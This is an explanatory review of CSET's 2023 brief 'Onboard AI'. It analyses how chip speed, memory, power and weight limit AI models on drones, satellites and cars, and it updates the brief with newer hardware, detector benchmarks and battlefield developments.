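# "Onboard AI: Constraints and Limitations", the CSET brief on hardware limits for AI on drones and other military platforms

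## What is the "Onboard AI" brief, and why run AI on the device at all?

*Onboard AI* (2023), by Kyle Miller and Andrew Lohn, is a policy brief about running AI on drones, satellites, cars and other machines that carry their own computers. Miller and Lohn argue that these machines often cannot supply the computing speed, memory and power that the best AI models need, so they have to use smaller models, which usually make more mistakes. People who plan around laboratory results will therefore tend to expect too much of AI in the field.

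The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University where Miller and Lohn work, published the brief in August 2023. Their data on AI models stop at December 2022, so "the best model" in the brief means the best as of that month. The brief covers small drones and the Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance aircraft, but also extends beyond the military to Tesla cars, the International Space Station, a briefcase-sized European satellite and translation on smartphones. It opens with NASA's two-billion-dollar Perseverance rover, whose main computer uses a re-engineered 1990s processor because a faster commercial chip would not survive the radiation.

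### The basic terms, on one drone

A small drone might use an AI model to find trucks in its camera feed. The model is a large mathematical function that takes in the pixels of an image and outputs boxes around objects, each with a name and a confidence score. The function has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in advance by training the model on example images. Training happens elsewhere and uses none of the drone's resources. The drone only performs inference, which means running the finished model on a new image to get an output.

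Developers usually run their best models on data-centre chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) that sit on large boards, draw mains power and have plenty of cooling. A drone is an edge device, meaning a machine that operates in the field. Onboard AI means the drone's own chip does the inference without help from a remote computer.

Two quantities with confusingly similar abbreviations determine whether the chip can keep up. FLOPs, with a small s, are the operations a model needs to produce one output, which here means processing one image. FLOPS, with a capital S, are the operations a chip can perform per second. Dividing the model's FLOPs by the chip's FLOPS gives the shortest possible time per image. If a model needs 100 billion operations per image and the chip performs a trillion per second, each image takes at least a tenth of a second, so the drone can process at most ten images a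 second. A real chip is slower because it also spends time moving data and rarely works at its peak rate.

The chip also needs working memory, which holds the parameters and intermediate results while the calculation runs. This is separate from storage, which keeps the model when the drone is off. A fast chip helps little if the model does not fit in working memory.

### How Miller and Lohn reached their verdicts

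"Onboard AI" is based almost entirely on desk research. It covers devices that operate in the air, on land and in space, chosen because enough public information was available to judge them. It takes the speed, memory, power draw and board size of their chips mainly from manufacturers' websites and a hardware database. For the models that lead standard benchmarks, it takes the number of parameters and the operations per image from the original publications. It then compares the two sets of figures to judge whether the leading model would run on the device. Where it would not, the brief looks for a model that would and notes the loss of accuracy.

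The hands-on tests were small. Miller and Lohn ran a large and a small version of YOLOv7, a family of object-detection models, on one photograph of people and trucks. They compared Google's online and offline French-to-English translations. They also loaded the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models onto a data-centre GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, and had to cut the input size before it would run.

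So the verdicts are estimates of feasibility, made without flying a model on a drone. Miller and Lohn acknowledge that they found very little public data on how much memory the models need, and that chip makers quote speeds in units that are hard to compare. I don't expect the resulting errors to be biased in one direction.

 

Peak speeds overstate how fast a chip runs a real model, because the model uses only part of the chip's capacity. Counting only floating-point operations can understate a chip's speed, since some onboard chips are far faster at the whole-number arithmetic that compressed models use.

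The brief closes with three recommendations for governments and companies. They should accept that many systems will perform worse in the field than in laboratory demonstrations, and put more work into testing them. They should recognise that adversaries face hardware limits too, though some may tolerate poorer performance. And they should fund research that narrows the gap between laboratory and field performance, both by making models smaller and faster and by making onboard chips more efficient.

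### The case for computing onboard

Miller and Lohn give several reasons why a drone can't always make up for its weak chip by sending images to a bigger computer.

Delay is the most general reason to run AI on the device. A self-driving car has to react to the road continuously, and sending data to a distant data centre and waiting for a response would force it to drive more slowly. A broken connection can be worse than a slow one, and in robot-assisted surgery it can threaten the patient's life.

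In war, the enemy tries to break a drone's connection by jamming it, which means flooding its radio frequencies with noise until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that both sides in Ukraine do this and that Russian forces have also jammed GPS, the satellite signals drones use to find their position, across whole areas. A drone that recognises a truck by itself can carry on after losing the link. The enemy may instead listen to the link or feed false data into it.

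Transmitting by radio also reveals the sender's location. Miller and Lohn raise this as a danger to the individual soldier. CSIS gives a larger example, the Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka that Ukrainian forces repeatedly found and struck, and notes that antennas, generators and vehicles make a command post highly visible. Onboard computing reduces this exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because a drone must still transmit to report what it found. It can, however, send coordinates instead of streaming video.

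A shared computer is also a single point of failure. If one hub runs the models for a dozen drones, destroying it leaves all of them without AI.

Privacy is the main civilian reason for running AI on the device. Apple runs face recognition on the iPhone because its privacy policy involves encrypting user data sent to the cloud, so it couldn't do the recognition there.

### Does the computing have to be onboard?

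These are good reasons to keep some computing on the device, but they do not show that all of it has to be there. CSET's *Summary of ‘Onboard AI’*, a one-page version of the brief, says only that remote computing cannot "always" get around the limits. In the full brief, Miller and Lohn exclude any help from a data centre or nearby server, including "cloudlets", small data centres close to the user. Their analysis therefore shows what a device can do on its own, but leaves open how often it has to work that way.

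The brief's endnotes mention one alternative to running AI on the device, the US Army's Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN). Miller and Lohn describe this vehicle as a mobile, rugged data centre, meant to take in data from many devices, run AI on the data and send back the results. *TITAN Brings Together Systems For Next Generation Intelligence Capabilities* (Higgins, 2021) described an early plan for a ground station that would draw on sensors in space, in the air and on the ground. TITAN has since reached production. In September 2026, the Army announced orders worth $192 million for eight vehicles, an average of $24 million each, on top of ten prototypes already delivered, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*.

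In Lawrence's account, TITAN's software sifts images and intercepted signals and proposes targets, an analyst approves or rejects them, and the approved ones go to units with long-range weapons. Unlike helping a drone to see, this work doesn't require an answer within a fraction of a second. The vehicle is also the sort of hub whose loss Miller and Lohn worry about, and it is still subject to limits on size and weight. The advanced version has more room for antennas and processing, while the basic one is more mobile, according to Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks* (2026).

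SteelEagle, a Carnegie Mellon University project with US Army support, is a much closer test of the premise. To save weight, its drones carry almost no computing power and send their video over a mobile network to a server on the ground, which analyzes it and steers them. *Flying on Auto Pilot at the Edge* (Blakley, 2024) explains that American rules let licensed pilots fly drones under 250 grams over people without advance permission, and sums up the design problem as "compute equals weight and weight is bad".

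In *The OODA Loop of Cloudlet-based Autonomous Drones*, Bala, Chanana and colleagues measured how much delay this adds by timing each stage, from the camera capturing a scene to the drone starting to respond. They used a 550-gram commercial drone, a 53-gram computer to relay its video, and ordinary 4G.

| Stage | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Drone captures and encodes video | 253 ms |
| 4G link to the server | 39 ms |
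| Server decodes the video | 32 ms |
| 4G link back to the drone | 30 ms |
| Drone begins to act on the command | 173 ms |
| Total, before any AI model runs | 527 ms |

The radio link accounts for 69 milliseconds, or 13% of the total. That is much less than you would expect from the argument about delay, but offloading also adds the time needed to compress the video and unpack it on a server. The team could not separate the camera's share of the first 253 milliseconds from the encoder's, so offloading adds somewhere between about 100 and 350 milliseconds in all.

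Delays of that size matter for some tasks. The researchers flew the drone through a slalom of flags and scored it by dividing its time on an empty course by its time among the flags, so a perfect score is 1. SteelEagle scored between 0.13 and 0.20. Adding 250 milliseconds of delay cut the scores roughly in half, and with 500 milliseconds the drone could no longer reliably finish the tightest course. A 249-gram consumer drone that avoids obstacles with its own chip scored between 0.39 and 0.57, but it also has more cameras, which makes the comparison imperfect. A human pilot flying the SteelEagle drone over the same video link scored between 0.46 and 0.76, so delay cannot explain all of the difference.

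The server did better at following a moving target. It kept a small robot in view at every speed tested, up to 3.5 metres per second, and beat the human pilot at the two higher speeds. The consumer drone could not attempt this test because its built-in software recognises people and vehicles but not the robot. Bala and colleagues suggest letting the drone avoid obstacles by itself and having the server handle recognition that needs a larger or more flexible model. CSIS recommends a similar mix for armies, with central computing backed by enough local autonomy to survive a lost connection. The SteelEagle tests do not show how this arrangement would perform under attack. The team added delay and dropped frames to imitate a busy network or server, which is a milder problem than an enemy cutting the link.

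A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming by unwinding a thin glass fibre behind it as it flies. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Such drones spread in Ukraine after the brief appeared. By September 2026 they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). That figure covers one force, not the whole army. Russia is also using more fibre-optic drones. A Ukrainian presidential adviser reported that Russian forces had stepped up their use in several sectors in November, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

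The cable also has drawbacks. The drone must carry the reel and can fly only as far as the fibre reaches, though reels have become much longer. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km*, reports that reels of up to 100 kilometres are on sale in Russia. Fibre is also in short supply because AI data centres use enormous amounts of it. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* cites a Ukrainian defence firm that reported a tenfold price rise.

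Drones flown over a fibre cable also still need a human pilot. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes fibre as an adaptation that avoids jamming and works beyond the radio horizon, the distance at which the ground blocks the signal, but most of these drones are still only as good as the person flying them. In principle, the same cable could connect a light drone to a GPU next to the pilot, letting it use a large model without a radio link, though with the encoding delays found in SteelEagle. Drones most need a capable onboard chip where neither a cable nor a radio link will reach, and for split-second reactions such as dodging a tree.

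## How do power, weight, memory and speed limit what a drone can run?

### Power

A drone's AI chip runs off the same battery as its motors, which take most of the energy. Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs*, put the share left for electronics at about 5 to 15%. Drones that weigh a kilogram or more typically draw at least 100 watts. At 100 watts, the flight controller, sensors and AI chip share 5 to 15 watts.

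The H100, the fastest data-centre card listed in the brief, draws up to 350 watts. At that power, it would cut the flight time of a drone that draws 100 watts by more than three-quarters, even without counting the card's weight.

Designers can go above 15% if they accept a shorter flight. *Quantifying the Design-Space Tradeoffs in Autonomous Drones* (Hadidi, Asgari and colleagues, 2021) uses the specifications of about 300 commercial parts to estimate how much power drones of different sizes use for computing. A 3-watt board took less than 5% of the drone's power, and a 20-watt board took about 10% on average while the drone was moving. Small commercial drones that hovered while doing heavy computing, such as face recognition, used 10 to 20% of their power for it. More efficient computing could add up to about five minutes of flight for those drones.

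### Weight

A drone also uses energy to carry a chip, even when the chip is switched off. In *A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones*, Palossi, Loquercio and colleagues (2018) measured the effects of weight and computation separately by timing how long a palm-sized, 27-gram drone could hover on one battery. The bare drone lasted about 440 seconds. It lasted about 350 seconds when carrying a 5-gram AI board that was switched off, and about 340 when the board was running a small network that steers and detects obstacles. The board's weight therefore accounted for roughly 90 of the 100 lost seconds.

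This is about what you would expect from physics. For an ideal rotor, the power needed to hover grows as weight^1.5, so going from 27 to 32 grams should take 29% more power and cut flight time from 440 seconds to about 340.

The chip's power draw matters more on a larger drone with a board that uses more power. Suppose a one-kilogram drone hovers on 100 watts and carries a Jetson TX2, an NVIDIA board that Hadidi and colleagues list at 85 grams and 10 watts. By the same formula, the board's weight would shorten the flight by about 12%, and running it would cut another 7 percentage points. The chip itself is only a small part of the load. Miller and Lohn note that packaging can make a chip ten times heavier, and a chip that draws more power also needs a bigger battery.

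### Speed

Miller and Lohn's tables give the figures needed to estimate how fast a drone could process images, but not the estimates themselves. The smallest YOLOv7 detector needs 13.8 billion operations per image, while the largest, which makes fewer mistakes, needs 843 billion. The Jetson Nano, an NVIDIA module from 2019, draws 5 to 10 watts and performs up to 471 billion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

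Small model: 471 ÷ 13.8 ≈ 34 images per second

Large model: 843 ÷ 471 ≈ 1.8 seconds per image

A time of 1.8 seconds may be fine for counting parked trucks, but it is far too slow for avoiding trees. Palossi and colleagues tested how many images per second a drone needs to process to stop for an obstacle. They flew their drone by hand at 4 metres per second and made an obstacle appear at the end of the track when the drone had 4 metres left to stop. They later fed the recorded images to the network at different rates. The network signalled a stop in time at 10 images per second but not at 5.

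Palossi and colleagues also calculated that their network would ideally need about 10 million clock cycles per image, but on the real chip it took 14.6 million. Some of the chip's eight cores finished early and waited for the others. The chip also spent cycles rearranging data and moving it between memories. The team had carefully tuned this program for one network on one chip, so ordinary software will probably do worse.

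The shortfall also depends on the model. In the speeds that Miller and Lohn collected, the large version of YOLOv7 processes 36 images per second on a V100, an older data-centre GPU, which works out to 30 trillion operations per second. The small version processes 286 images per second, but that takes only 4 trillion operations per second. A small model often doesn't give a big chip enough work at once to use all of it.

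The 30 trillion figure is higher than the 28 trillion that the brief lists as the V100's maximum because the listed maximum leaves out the chip's matrix units, circuits built for the multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work.

Heat also limits speed, because a chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to cool down. *Computing on the Fly*, a report on civilian drones by Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026), warns that this makes delays irregular when the drone has the least room for error. The report also notes that AI software rarely comes with a guaranteed maximum time per image. A drone that averages ten images per second may still take too long to process one at a critical moment.

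### The same sum on a current chip

Low-power chips have improved a lot since the Jetson Nano. A current counterpart, the Jetson Orin Nano, is smaller than a credit card, and its 8-gigabyte version has power modes of 7, 15 and 25 watts (NVIDIA, 2026). The table shows each chip's listed speed on 16-bit numbers, without matrix units, divided by the computation each of the two detectors needs.

| Chip | Power | Operations per second | Small YOLOv7, at best | Large YOLOv7, at best |
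|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 10 W | 0.47 trillion | 34 images/s | 0.6 images/s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 15 W | 2.56 trillion | 186 images/s | 3 images/s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, fastest mode | 25 W | 4.16 trillion | 301 images/s | 5 images/s |
| H100 | 350 W | 205 trillion | 14,800 images/s | 243 images/s |

With its matrix units, the same module can perform 17 trillion operations per second, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the 25-watt mode. That is about four times the data sheet's figure for the ordinary cores. At that rate the large YOLOv7 could reach 20 images per second, though it will run slower in practice. NVIDIA measured 6 images per second for Grounding DINO, which detects whatever objects the user names in words, and 158 for a standard image classifier.

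A model that was far too slow for live video on the Jetson Nano is now borderline fast enough on a module that a small drone can lift. Power is still tight, because 25 watts is well over the share a 100-watt drone usually has for computing, and 15 watts uses that whole share.

NVIDIA advertises a speed of 67 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the Orin Nano, but the data sheet gives 33 trillion for ordinary models. The higher figure applies only when developers have set many of the model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern that the chip can skip.

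Bigger drones can carry more powerful computers. NVIDIA rates the Jetson AGX Orin at up to 275 trillion operations per second, about four times its rating for the Orin Nano. "Onboard AI" lists one version of the AGX Orin as using 15 to 40 watts.

### Memory

Memory rarely stops a drone from running an object detector. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the large version of YOLOv7, with 152 million parameters, takes about 0.3 gigabytes, and the small version, with 6 million, takes about 0.01. Intermediate results also need some space, but even the Jetson Nano has 4 gigabytes.

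The tiniest drones are an exception. The chip that Palossi and colleagues used had half a megabyte of main on-chip memory, but their network's parameters needed more than one megabyte, so they had to keep the parameters on a separate memory chip and fetch them layer by layer.

Language models are much larger. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small one from Meta, has 8 billion parameters. Stored at 16 bits each, they need 16 gigabytes of memory, twice what the Orin Nano has. Quantisation, which stores them in fewer bits, can reduce this to about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The model then fits, with some room left for intermediate results.

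It still won't run quickly, because of how language models produce text. They write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the chip has to read essentially all of the parameters from memory for each one. This sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the chip can read from memory per second. The Orin Nano can read 102 gigabytes per second in its fastest mode. At 4 gigabytes per token, that limits it to about 25 tokens per second (102 ÷ 4), and NVIDIA measured 19.

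Faster arithmetic would hardly help, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion in total, so a chip that performs 17 trillion operations per second could in principle generate about a thousand tokens per second. Using fewer bits per parameter does help, as long as the model still works well enough, because the chip has less data to read.

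Detectors mostly avoid this bottleneck because they reuse each parameter many times per image. The large YOLOv7 performs about 5,600 operations per parameter for each image. On the Orin Nano, reading the model's parameters once would take about 3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take at least 50.

### The brief's error of units

In several places, Miller and Lohn compare a model's operations per image with a chip's operations per second, and wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the chip's capacity if the first number is bigger. The chip would just take more than a second to process each image, as a car going 60 kilometres an hour takes more than an hour to travel 100 kilometres. The corrected calculations below use the brief's figures but do not appear in it.

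A briefcase-sized European satellite used an Intel chip called the Myriad 2 to discard cloudy pictures. The brief says that CoAtNet-7, one of the best image classifiers of 2022, needs over twice the compute that the satellite has. CoAtNet-7 needs 2,586 billion operations per image, and Intel claims the chip can do 1,000 billion per second, so the satellite would take about 2.6 seconds per image. Miller and Lohn doubt Intel's claim, but even at a tenth of that speed, each image would take about 26 seconds, which could be acceptable for a satellite that stores its pictures before sending them down.

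Memory is a more convincing obstacle, and the brief mentions it in an endnote. CoAtNet-7 has 2.44 billion parameters, which take up 4.9 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than the 4 gigabytes the brief lists for the Myriad 2. The chip may actually have only half a gigabyte, since chip makers often label memory in gigabits and 4 gigabits is half a gigabyte. Quantising the model to 8 bits would shrink it to 2.4 gigabytes, which would fit in 4 gigabytes but not in half a gigabyte.

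The brief makes the same mistake with Tesla's self-driving chip. It lists the chip at 600 billion floating-point operations per second and says that the large YOLOv7, which needs 843 billion per image, exceeds its capacity. It then suggests that a slightly smaller version, at 515 billion, probably fits. On these numbers, the first model would take 1.4 seconds per image and the second 0.9 seconds, which are both too slow for driving.

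The brief's table also lists the same chip at 73.7 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. If developers quantise the large YOLOv7 to 8 bits, it could reach 87 images per second. That is more than enough for one camera at 30 images per second but not quite enough for three, and a Tesla has several. Whether the chip is fast enough depends almost entirely on which of the two speeds you use, and the 8-bit speed is more relevant to a compressed model.

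Comparing the two quantities directly gives the right answer only if the job allows exactly one second per image. A chip that passes the brief's test can still be ten or thirty times too slow for live video, while a chip that fails may be fast enough for work that can wait.

The brief's broader point about small drones still holds. On a Jetson Nano, the large YOLOv7 is too slow to follow live video, so a designer would have to use a smaller model and accept more mistakes. The brief has much less support for saying that a chip lacks the compute to run a model at all.

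### Limits of particular platforms

Some machines, such as spacecraft, face limits that have little to do with their size. Their radiation-hardened chips, like the one in the Perseverance rover, are expensive and slow. The fastest hardened chip whose speed Miller and Lohn give performs 3.7 billion operations per second. It would take almost 4 seconds to run the small YOLOv7 on one image and almost 4 minutes to run the large one. The Jetson Nano is over a hundred times faster and uses less power.

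The European satellite could use an ordinary chip because it was an experiment and didn't have to last. The International Space Station also uses ordinary chips, since astronauts can replace them. Most satellites have no crew, so they have to keep the chips they launched with, and operators expect many of them to work for decades.

Cars have large batteries, but regulations and industry standards require safety-related systems, including the computers, to run on a separate power source. Tesla therefore designed its self-driving hardware to use only 100 watts. It also installs two chips so that the car can keep driving if one fails. The second chip adds weight and cost without necessarily letting Tesla use a bigger model. Tesla's head of AI said in 2018 that larger networks were more accurate but that the company couldn't deploy them because of limited computing power. Waymo, by contrast,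 says its cars carry server-grade GPUs.

Russia's Orlan-10 is limited by its old processor. Investigators who took apart captured aircraft found a computer module whose graphics accelerator dates from 2005. Miller and Lohn say it can run few if any vision models. They put its speed at 1.6 billion operations per second, a figure from Wikipedia that they could not confirm. At that speed, the small version of YOLOv7 would take about 9 seconds per image and the large version about 9 minutes.

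"Few if any" is still a slight overstatement. The navigation network on the palm-sized drone needs only about 0.08 billion operations per image, so the Orlan's accelerator could in principle run it 20 times a second, if someone could get the software to work on such an old chip. Replacing the processor would be more useful. Miller and Lohn expect that to require some redesign, but a drone of the Orlan's size can carry a far better chip, and Russia has since put Jetson modules in other drones.

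## How much accuracy does a smaller model lose, and is the gap closing?

Miller and Lohn compare detectors by mean average precision, which they shorten to "precision". The shorthand is misleading because their figure of 57% for the large YOLOv7 does not mean that 57% of its detections are right.

### How the score works

The score depends partly on how well the model's boxes fit. Suppose a truck fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the model draws a same-sized box 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so their overlap is 4,000 ÷ 6,000, or 0.67. COCO, the standard test for detectors, uses ten thresholds for how much overlap counts as a hit, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. This box is a hit at only the four lowest.

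At each threshold, the test ranks the model's boxes by confidence and works down the list. Suppose there are two trucks and the model draws three boxes, which in order of confidence are around a truck, a shed and the other truck. One box out of one is correct when the test reaches the first truck, and two out of three are correct when it reaches the second. The average precision is the average of 1 and 0.67, or about 0.83. COCO does this over thousands of photographs for each of 80 kinds of object, and the final score is the mean over all kinds and thresholds.

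A detector that found every truck, never raised a false alarm and always drew its boxes as badly as in the first example would score only 40 out of 100. Real models show the same effect. In *YOLO Evolution*, Jegham, Koh and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest YOLO11, a 2024 detector, to find African wildlife. About 96% of its detections were right, but its mean average precision was 80.

### The loss in the brief's example

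The large YOLOv7 model scores 56.8 on COCO, and the small one, which needs about 60 times fewer operations per image, scores 38.7. Miller and Lohn call the small model about 35% worse, but the scores in their table give a drop of (56.8 − 38.7) ÷ 56.8 = 32%. They may have calculated from 60, a rounded score they also use for the large model.

Designers have more than these two models to choose from. In the same table, the standard YOLOv7 scores 51.4 with an eighth of the large version's operations. Another small detector from 2022, PP-YOLOE-S, scores 43.1 with about a quarter more operations than the small YOLOv7. Some slower detectors of the time were more accurate than the large YOLOv7, reaching about 65, which is 26 points above the small YOLOv7.

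Detectors also tend to do worse outside the laboratory. Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, blame unfamiliar light, weather, backgrounds and sensors, among other things. Miller and Lohn cite ObjectNet, a 2019 test on which models performed 40 to 45% worse than on other benchmarks. ObjectNet tests recognition, in which a model has to name an object but not locate it, so the drop can't be subtracted directly from a detector's COCO score. Unfamiliar images are also a separate problem from weak onboard chips, since a large model in a data centre can meet them too.

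### Narrow tasks need less model

The cloud detector on PhiSat-1, a briefcase-sized European satellite, was right 96% of the time. Miller and Lohn report that storing its numbers less precisely had a negligible effect on accuracy because the task was so simple.

Miller and Lohn contrast this with ImageNet, a test that asks models to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. CoAtNet-7 gets 90.9% right and a smaller model, DaViT-B, gets 86.9%. They say the smaller model has six times fewer parameters and needs seven times fewer calculations, but their table shows 28 times fewer parameters and 56 times fewer calculations. The figures in their text roughly fit a different model, DaViT-H, which gets 90.2% right. A classifier therefore loses less accuracy for a given reduction in size than their text suggests. The four-point drop still matters, because it raises the share of wrong answers from 9%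 to 13%.

Translation also loses little accuracy when it runs on a phone. Miller and Lohn found that Google's online French-to-English translations were somewhat closer to a human's than the offline ones, but the practical difference was small. The one troubling error they found was in a news story about an air raid siren in Kyiv. A reader of the offline version could think that three politicians had to take shelter, when only Ursula von der Leyen did. Research they cite suggests that the amount of example text limits translation quality more than model size does, though models that handle many languages at once do seem to need more parameters.

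Jegham and colleagues come closest in their experiments to what a drone designer would do. They fine-tuned ready-made detectors, training them further on pictures of the objects they will have to find. The largest YOLO11 needs about 30 times as many operations per image as the smallest.

| Pictures used | Kinds of object | Score of smallest YOLO11 | Score of largest YOLO11 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
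| African wildlife | 4 | 80.2 | 79.5 | none |
| Ships | 1 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 5% |
| Traffic signs | 24 | 66.8 | 78.4 | 15% |

Miller and Lohn expected the accuracy gap between large and small models to persist after fine-tuning. It persisted for traffic signs but nearly vanished for ships and wildlife.

The wildlife result may partly reflect a shortage of pictures. Large models can memorise a small training set instead of learning from it, so with more data they might be more accurate than small ones. On ships, the small model is only slightly less accurate than the large one, but both do badly. The ships are tiny in the pictures and point in all directions. A drone looking for vehicles from high up faces much the same problem, and a bigger model of this type would barely help.

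### How developers shrink a model

Quantisation rounds a model's parameters so that each can be stored in fewer bits. Suppose the parameters in one part of a model lie between −0.5 and 0.8. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, about 0.005 apart, and 0.25 rounds to 0.249. With 4 bits there are only 16, about 0.087 apart, and 0.25 rounds to 0.28.

Developers can round a model's numbers after training, or simulate the rounding during training so that the model adjusts to it. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (Pavel, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 283 papers, reports that the second approach makes models 4 to 12 times smaller and keeps accuracy within 3% of the original. With fewer than 4 bits per number, accuracy falls much faster.

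Pruning removes the parameters that matter least. On a family of image classifiers called ResNet, removing whole groups of parameters cut computation by 60 to 74% and accuracy by about 1%. The pruned models ran 1.8 to 2.9 times faster on edge hardware, less than the 2.5 to 3.9 times that the cut in computation would suggest. Pruning without the usual retraining loses more accuracy. One such method lost 3.55% for a 1.7-fold saving. Developers can also remove scattered individual parameters, sometimes more than 90% of them, but ordinary chips gain little speed from this because they can't efficiently skip the removed parameters.

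Distillation trains a small model on a large one's outputs. For a blurred photograph, the large model might assign 70% to truck, 25% to bus and 5% to car, which carries more information than the bare label "truck". Distillation usually makes the small model more accurate than ordinary training would, though usually still less accurate than the large model. In one experiment that Pavel and colleagues describe, distillation raised a compact classifier's accuracy from 94.3% to 97.9%.

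None of these methods comes close to the 60-fold saving from using the smaller YOLOv7 model instead of the larger one. Even if pruning made the larger model 2.9 times faster, it would process fewer than two images per second on the Jetson Nano. Designers who need to process live video on such a chip are better off starting with a model built to be small and then quantising it.

### The brief's four futures

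Miller and Lohn set out four ways in which onboard AI could develop, without predicting which will happen.

| | Model demands stabilise | Model demands grow |
|---|---|---|
| **Onboard hardware improves** | The best models run in the field | Both grow and the gap persists |
| **Onboard hardware stagnates** | Both slow down and the gap persists | The gap widens |

Onboard hardware has clearly improved, as the newer Jetson modules show. Whether model demands have grown depends on the task.

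In object detection, newer models get more accuracy from the same amount of computation. The next table compares detectors in the brief with YOLO26, a 2026 model family from Ultralytics. The YOLO26 figures come from *COCO 数据集*, a page in Ultralytics' Chinese-language documentation.

| Score at the end of 2022 (operations per image) | Score in 2026 (operations per image) |
|---|---|
| 43.1 (17 billion) | 48.6 (21 billion) |
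| 50.0 (62 billion) | 53.1 (68 billion) |
| 53.1 (190 billion) | 57.5 (194 billion) |

The largest YOLO26 scores slightly higher than the large YOLOv7 with less than a quarter of the operations. By the same calculation as in the previous section, the Jetson Orin Nano could run it at up to 21 images per second in its fastest mode, compared with 5 for the large YOLOv7.

Some of the progress comes from removing waste. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, dropped a component that helped place the edges of boxes and accounted for 20% of the operations in the smallest YOLO11. They also fixed a training flaw that could leave out the smallest objects entirely, which should matter for drones. More training data also helps. Another family of detectors, presented in *GTR* (2026), gained about 3 points at every model size from extra training on a second collection of pictures,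 which brought the smallest model's score to 53.6.

However, the gap between the smallest and largest models in a family has hardly changed. It was 18.1 points for YOLOv7 and is 16.6 for YOLO26. For YOLO27, which Ultralytics has previewed, it is 18.1, based on preliminary scores of 42.3 and 60.4. Developers keep offering a wide range of sizes, so the smallest model will always do much worse than the largest. This gap is a poor measure of progress in onboard AI because the scores at both ends have risen.

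### Steckler's 30%

Steckler is more pessimistic. He wrote in August 2026 that the best detectors available on edge devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and that the type of model usually put on drones has generally plateaued.

Steckler cites a March 2026 version of the review by Sapkota and Karkee for the 30% figure. The review compares COCO scores, as well as speeds on an ordinary processor and a data-centre GPU, but includes no drone tests. Steckler does not show his calculation. The most likely one compares the smallest YOLO26, which the review lists at 39.8, with the best rival, DEIM-D-FINE-X, at 56.5, a difference of about 30%.

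Comparing the smallest YOLO26 with DEIM-D-FINE-X does not really compare the field with the laboratory. *YOLO26* (2026), an independent analysis of Ultralytics' models, reports that DEIM-D-FINE-X has 61.7 million parameters, less than half as many as the large YOLOv7. Many drones can also run a better model than the smallest YOLO26. The large version scores about 53 in the same review and needs 86 billion operations per image, so an Orin Nano at 15 watts could run it at up to 30 images per second. The accuracy loss would then be about 6%.

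Small models still seem to be improving, but slowly. There is more support for a plateau, at least up to early 2026. Jegham and colleagues, whom Steckler also cites, fine-tuned 33 detectors from seven generations. An updated version of YOLOv5, a 2020 design, got the best score on traffic signs, ahead of every YOLOv12 model. But they had only about 3,200 pictures of signs, which may have limited the scores. On COCO, Sapkota and Karkee list scores of 34.3, 37.3, 39.5 and 39.8 for the smallest models in four successive Ultralytics families. Those scores appear to level off, but Ultralytics now lists the last of those models at 40.9, and the YOLO27 preview scores 1.4 points higher still.

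### Language models

The best language models now need more computing power, but small devices have also become more capable. In 2023, Miller and Lohn cited OPT-175B, which needed 16 high-performance GPUs. The smaller LLaMA model strained their data-centre GPU, but its slightly larger successor, Llama 3.1 8B, runs on the Orin Nano once developers quantise it.

Much smaller language models also exist, such as MobileLLM-600M, which is included in the survey by Pavel and colleagues. Its 600 million parameters take up only 0.3 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the Orin Nano's memory bandwidth would allow it to generate up to 340 tokens per second. Models that small contain far less knowledge and are worse at reasoning. Language models may also lose more performance than image classifiers when parts of them are removed. Removing 20% of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 left it with about 91% of its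 original performance.

Models that combine vision and language are improving as well. YOLOE-26, an extension of YOLO26, detects objects that a user describes in words. Jocher and colleagues report a score of 40.6 for its largest version on LVIS, a test with many more kinds of object than COCO. YOLOE-26 can't reason about a scene, however. According to Steckler, systems that can do so are still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations, and on a drone they take far longer to reach a decision than combat allows.

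### Two gaps

The brief's table of futures covers the gap between the model on a device and the best model anywhere. For a buyer, the gap between the onboard model and what the job requires matters more. If someone released a data-centre detector that scored 75 on COCO, every drone would fall further behind the best model but would still do its job as well as before.

The second gap can close while the first one grows. At the end of 2022, a job that needed a score of 56 required a model that used 515 billion operations per image. The largest YOLO26 meets that requirement with 194 billion. PhiSat-1 had almost no second gap, because its small model was good enough to filter out cloudy pictures, although far better classifiers existed on the ground.

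Requirements can also rise. If an enemy hides vehicles better or puts out convincing decoys, a detector that was good enough last year may no longer be good enough.

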